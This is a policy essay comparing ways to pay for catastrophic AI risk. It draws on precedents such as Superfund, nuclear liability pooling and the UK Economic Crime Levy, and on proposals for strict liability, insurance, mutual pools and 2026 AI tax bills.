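In 1980 the US Congress created Superfund to clean up abandoned toxic waste sites. The law makes polluters pay to clean up their own sites when officials can find those polluters. To fund cleanup of the other sites, Congress taxed crude oil, certain chemicals and corporate income. Before these taxes expired at the end of 1995, the oil tax was 9.7 cents a barrel (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Refiners paid this rate however carefully they handled their waste, so the tax raised money for cleanup but didn't reward refiners for being careful.

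For the next quarter-century, the programme relied mainly on general taxpayers. Chemistry World says that clean-ups almost stopped, although the programme's budget was still at least $1.2 billion in most years between 2008 and 2021. Congress restored the chemical taxes in 2021 at twice the old rates, raising the tax on chlorine from $2.70 to $5.40 a ton (EPA (2025)). It restored the oil tax a year later.

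The new taxes raised less than officials had projected, and they partly replaced other funding. For 2024, E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall* reports $1.2 billion of tax revenue and $538 million from the general budget. If Superfund would otherwise have received about $1.2 billion, less than half of the tax revenue added to its budget. Manufacturers want to abolish the chemical taxes again, and the American Chemistry Council lists two repeal bills from early 2025.

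The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has the same weakness. It pays for spill responses immediately, and officials can then seek repayment from whoever caused the spill. Most of its money comes from a tax on each barrel of oil. That tax lapsed in 1994, and by 2006 the fund was down to $485 million. Congress then revived the tax, and the balance reached $9.6 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). KPMG (2026) reports that the tax, by then 9 cents a barrel, expired again on 31 December 2025. A large balance helps in an emergency but also makes it easier to argue that the industry has paid enough.

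Britain's Economic Crime Levy, which began in 2022, aims to raise about £100 million a year to fight money laundering. Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses pay a fee that depends only on their size. For 2024–25, those with British revenue between £10.2 million and £36 million owed £10,000, those with up to £1 billion owed £36,000, and larger ones owed £500,000. The levy is cheap to administer, but a bank with weak controls pays the same as a careful bank of similar size. A firm owes an extra £464,000 once its revenue passes £1 billion, and an AI levy with size bands would create similar jumps.

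### The nuclear scheme

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor owners insure the public against accidents, and capped what they would have to pay in order to attract private investment. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to $158 million per reactor, whoever caused it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at

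$500 million + 95 × $158 million ≈ $15.5 billion.

A 5% surcharge can bring this to about $16 billion. Beyond that, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress has to decide whether victims need further relief, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

Reactor owners promise to pay into the shared layer after an accident, rather than funding it in advance. To protect their finances, the law also limits what they pay each year. In 2018 the limit was $19 million per reactor, or about $1.9 billion a year in total, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) warned that this could slow payments to victims. No accident has yet drawn on the shared layer. Claims from the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, came to about $71 million, well within the private insurance. A disaster like Fukushima would cost far more than the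 scheme could pay. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of that accident at ¥21.5 trillion (about $190 billion), or 12 times what the American layers could provide.

The shared promise may still have improved safety. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how reactor owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute once helped remove a utility's chief executive by telling the board and the regulator about warnings that managers had ignored. The owners also had other motives, since another accident could have turned the public against all of them.

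AI developers are harder to supervise in this way because anyone can copy an open-weight model, whereas a reactor stays where inspectors can visit it. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so each would have to promise much more. Five companies would need to contribute $3 billion each to match the shared nuclear layer.

### Making developers liable

Making developers compensate everyone they harm would be close to a Pigouvian charge, but nobody would have to set the rate in advance.

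Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American law rarely makes developers pay for harm their AI causes if they took the usual precautions, even when their engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. Weil would hold developers strictly liable, as courts do with people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, so that they pay for the harm no matter how careful they were.

Strict liability stops working when the harm exceeds what the developer owns. Its expected bill is

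p × min(L, A),

where A is the most it can pay. Suppose a developer can pay $50 billion, and its model has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe that costs $16 trillion, the estimate for COVID-19 in the United States. The expected harm is $16 billion a year, but the developer's expected bill is only $50 million.

Weil's remedy is to charge developers for near misses. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If a catastrophe would do L dollars of harm and n near misses happen for every catastrophe, each near miss should cost the developer about L/n. For a developer with $50 billion to pay from, this works for a $16 trillion catastrophe only if there are at least 320 near misses for each one. With ten near misses per catastrophe, it covers harms of up to $500 billion.

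Courts would have to estimate n and L, which nobody can do well. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout objects that such damages have no precedent and would give developers a very noisy signal. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and would tie the damages to small harms whose prevention also reduces the large risk.

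### Compulsory insurance and a shared pool

Both Weil and Trout want developers to carry liability insurance, but they disagree about whether to cap liability. Trout would cap it for AI catastrophes so that insurers can afford to cover them, and argues that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers scale back their work without making them more careful. Weil replies that a cap suits a scheme meant mainly to compensate victims, and that developers should slow down when their expected damages approach the benefits of a new model.

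The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, would require the largest AI developers to hire private auditors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers insurers. An auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. Cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that premiums would reflect risk, since small firms' measured security had no meaningful effect on what they paid. An insurer with a few large AI clients could afford to examine each one much more closely, but it would have almost no past claims to learn from.

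Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a mutual pool. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the others would cover the excess in proportion to their riskiness:

share of firm i = excess × rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ),

where r is a risk score based on measures such as compute and revenue. Suppose the excess is $140 billion and four other developers have scores of 3, 3, 2 and 2. A developer with a score of 3 owes $42 billion. If it had lowered its score to 2, it would owe about $31 billion. A score built from compute and revenue, however, rewards a company for being smaller and gives it no credit for better safeguards. The stronger incentive is to watch the other members, since any of them could cause the bill.

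The table tests these arrangements for five developers that can each pay $50 billion, with $10 billion of insurance for the one responsible.

| Harm | Paid by one developer alone | With insurance | With insurance and the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $200 billion | 25% | 30% | 100% |
| $16 trillion | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The pool makes a large difference in the middle row and almost none in the last. Even the middle row is optimistic, because a catastrophe caused by one developer would probably reduce the value of the others just as they had to pay. Reti and Weil (2026) suggest catastrophe bonds for losses above the insured layer in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. These would bring in outside money, but Beazley's cyber bonds were tiny compared with losses of this size.

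For the largest risks, Trout would have the government act as insurer and charge developers a premium that reflects the danger. This would in effect be a Pigouvian charge, and it could raise money before a disaster. If the yearly chance of a $16 trillion loss were 0.1%, the premium for the whole industry would be $16 billion a year. It would be $1.6 billion at 0.01% and $160 billion at 1%. The scheme therefore depends on an estimate of that chance, and experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100.

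Damages and insurance payouts go to victims, so liability funds resilience only indirectly. A liable developer might fund the screening of DNA orders if the screening cost less than it saved the developer in expected damages. But its rivals would benefit without paying, and Weil acknowledges that liability does little for public goods such as safety research. A mutual pool would help because its members would share the savings and could share the cost.

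Congress has begun to consider developers' liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

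### The tax proposals of 2026

The Vanderbilt University paper *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation and five general reforms. Some would correct specific harms, such as data centres' emissions and water use. None of the 34 would tax models according to their dangerous capabilities. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit, so a tax on profits would raise nothing from them for now.

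Three bills show where legislators want the money to go:

| Proposal | Who pays | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax (Casar, Jacobs and Foushee) | Major AI companies, on tokens or revenue | Jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
| AI Horizon Fund (Kelly) | Large technology companies, on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Worker programmes, small businesses and higher unemployment benefits |
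| Sovereign wealth fund (Sanders) | Companies with AI sales above $200 million a year, in shares | Dividends to the public, education, health care and housing |

The token tax would be 2% of the value of a company's tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A company that earned $10 billion from tokens worth $20 billion, perhaps because it gave many away with subscriptions, would owe $400 million instead of $300 million. Using both measures makes the tax harder to dodge. The rates would rise with unemployment, so a developer would not lower its tax by making its models safer.

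Senator Mark Kelly's fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it from the three taxes (Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026)). One of its stated purposes is to reduce harms from the growing use of AI, which might include funding resilience, but the programmes Roll Call describes are for workers and businesses.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would take half of each AI company's shares and put them in a public fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year, and that Sanders expects it to pay about $1,000 a person. Paying that to 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, which at 5% requires a fund worth $6.8 trillion. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the cash would have to come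 from company dividends, and Sanders admits that many AI companies don't yet make a profit. The fund could use its votes to block dangerous projects, but its income would depend on the success of the same companies.

Neither Osmonbekov nor Roll Call reports that any of this money is set aside for cyberdefence, biosecurity or emergency reserves. A 3% token tax on $100 billion of revenue would raise $3 billion a year. A tenth of that, $300 million, would be more than twice the resilience grants that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising in mid-2026.

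### Objections and replies

A tax on AI also falls on people who use it for defence. A hospital that spends $100,000 a year on AI security monitoring would pay up to $3,000 more under a 3% tax, while a criminal with a downloaded model would pay nothing. The government could refund the tax on security services, but companies would then have a reason to label other products as security. It would be better to spend the revenue on a shared security team. Because $3,000 is small next to the cost of staff, the hospital would probably be safer with the tax and the shared team than without them.

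Legislators can also divert the money or let the levy expire, as they did with Superfund. A separate account, a levy with no expiry date, and a rule that stops Congress from cutting the ordinary budget as the levy comes in would help, although a later Congress could repeal any of these.

Some companies may treat paying a levy as permission to cause harm. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the fines ended. Faivre and Cen raise the same concern about AI taxes. The day-care fines were small, and a charge that reflected the full harm would be harder to ignore. But no payment could make up for an engineered pandemic, so a government would still need the power to stop a model's release. The law could also state that paying a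 levy gives a company no protection in court.

Developers object most strongly to paying for crimes that other people commit. Under the cheapest-cost-avoider principle, a developer should pay if it could have blocked the misuse more cheaply than the victim could have prevented the damage, which will be true of only some attacks. A developer can also argue that the criminal would have used another model anyway. If there was an 80% chance of that, its model added only $20 million to the expected cost of a $100 million attack. But when several models would have worked equally well, every developer can make this argument, and the victims may recover nothing. A levy on all developers avoids that problem because nobody has to trace the attack to a particular model, but it gives each company less reason to improve its own safeguards.
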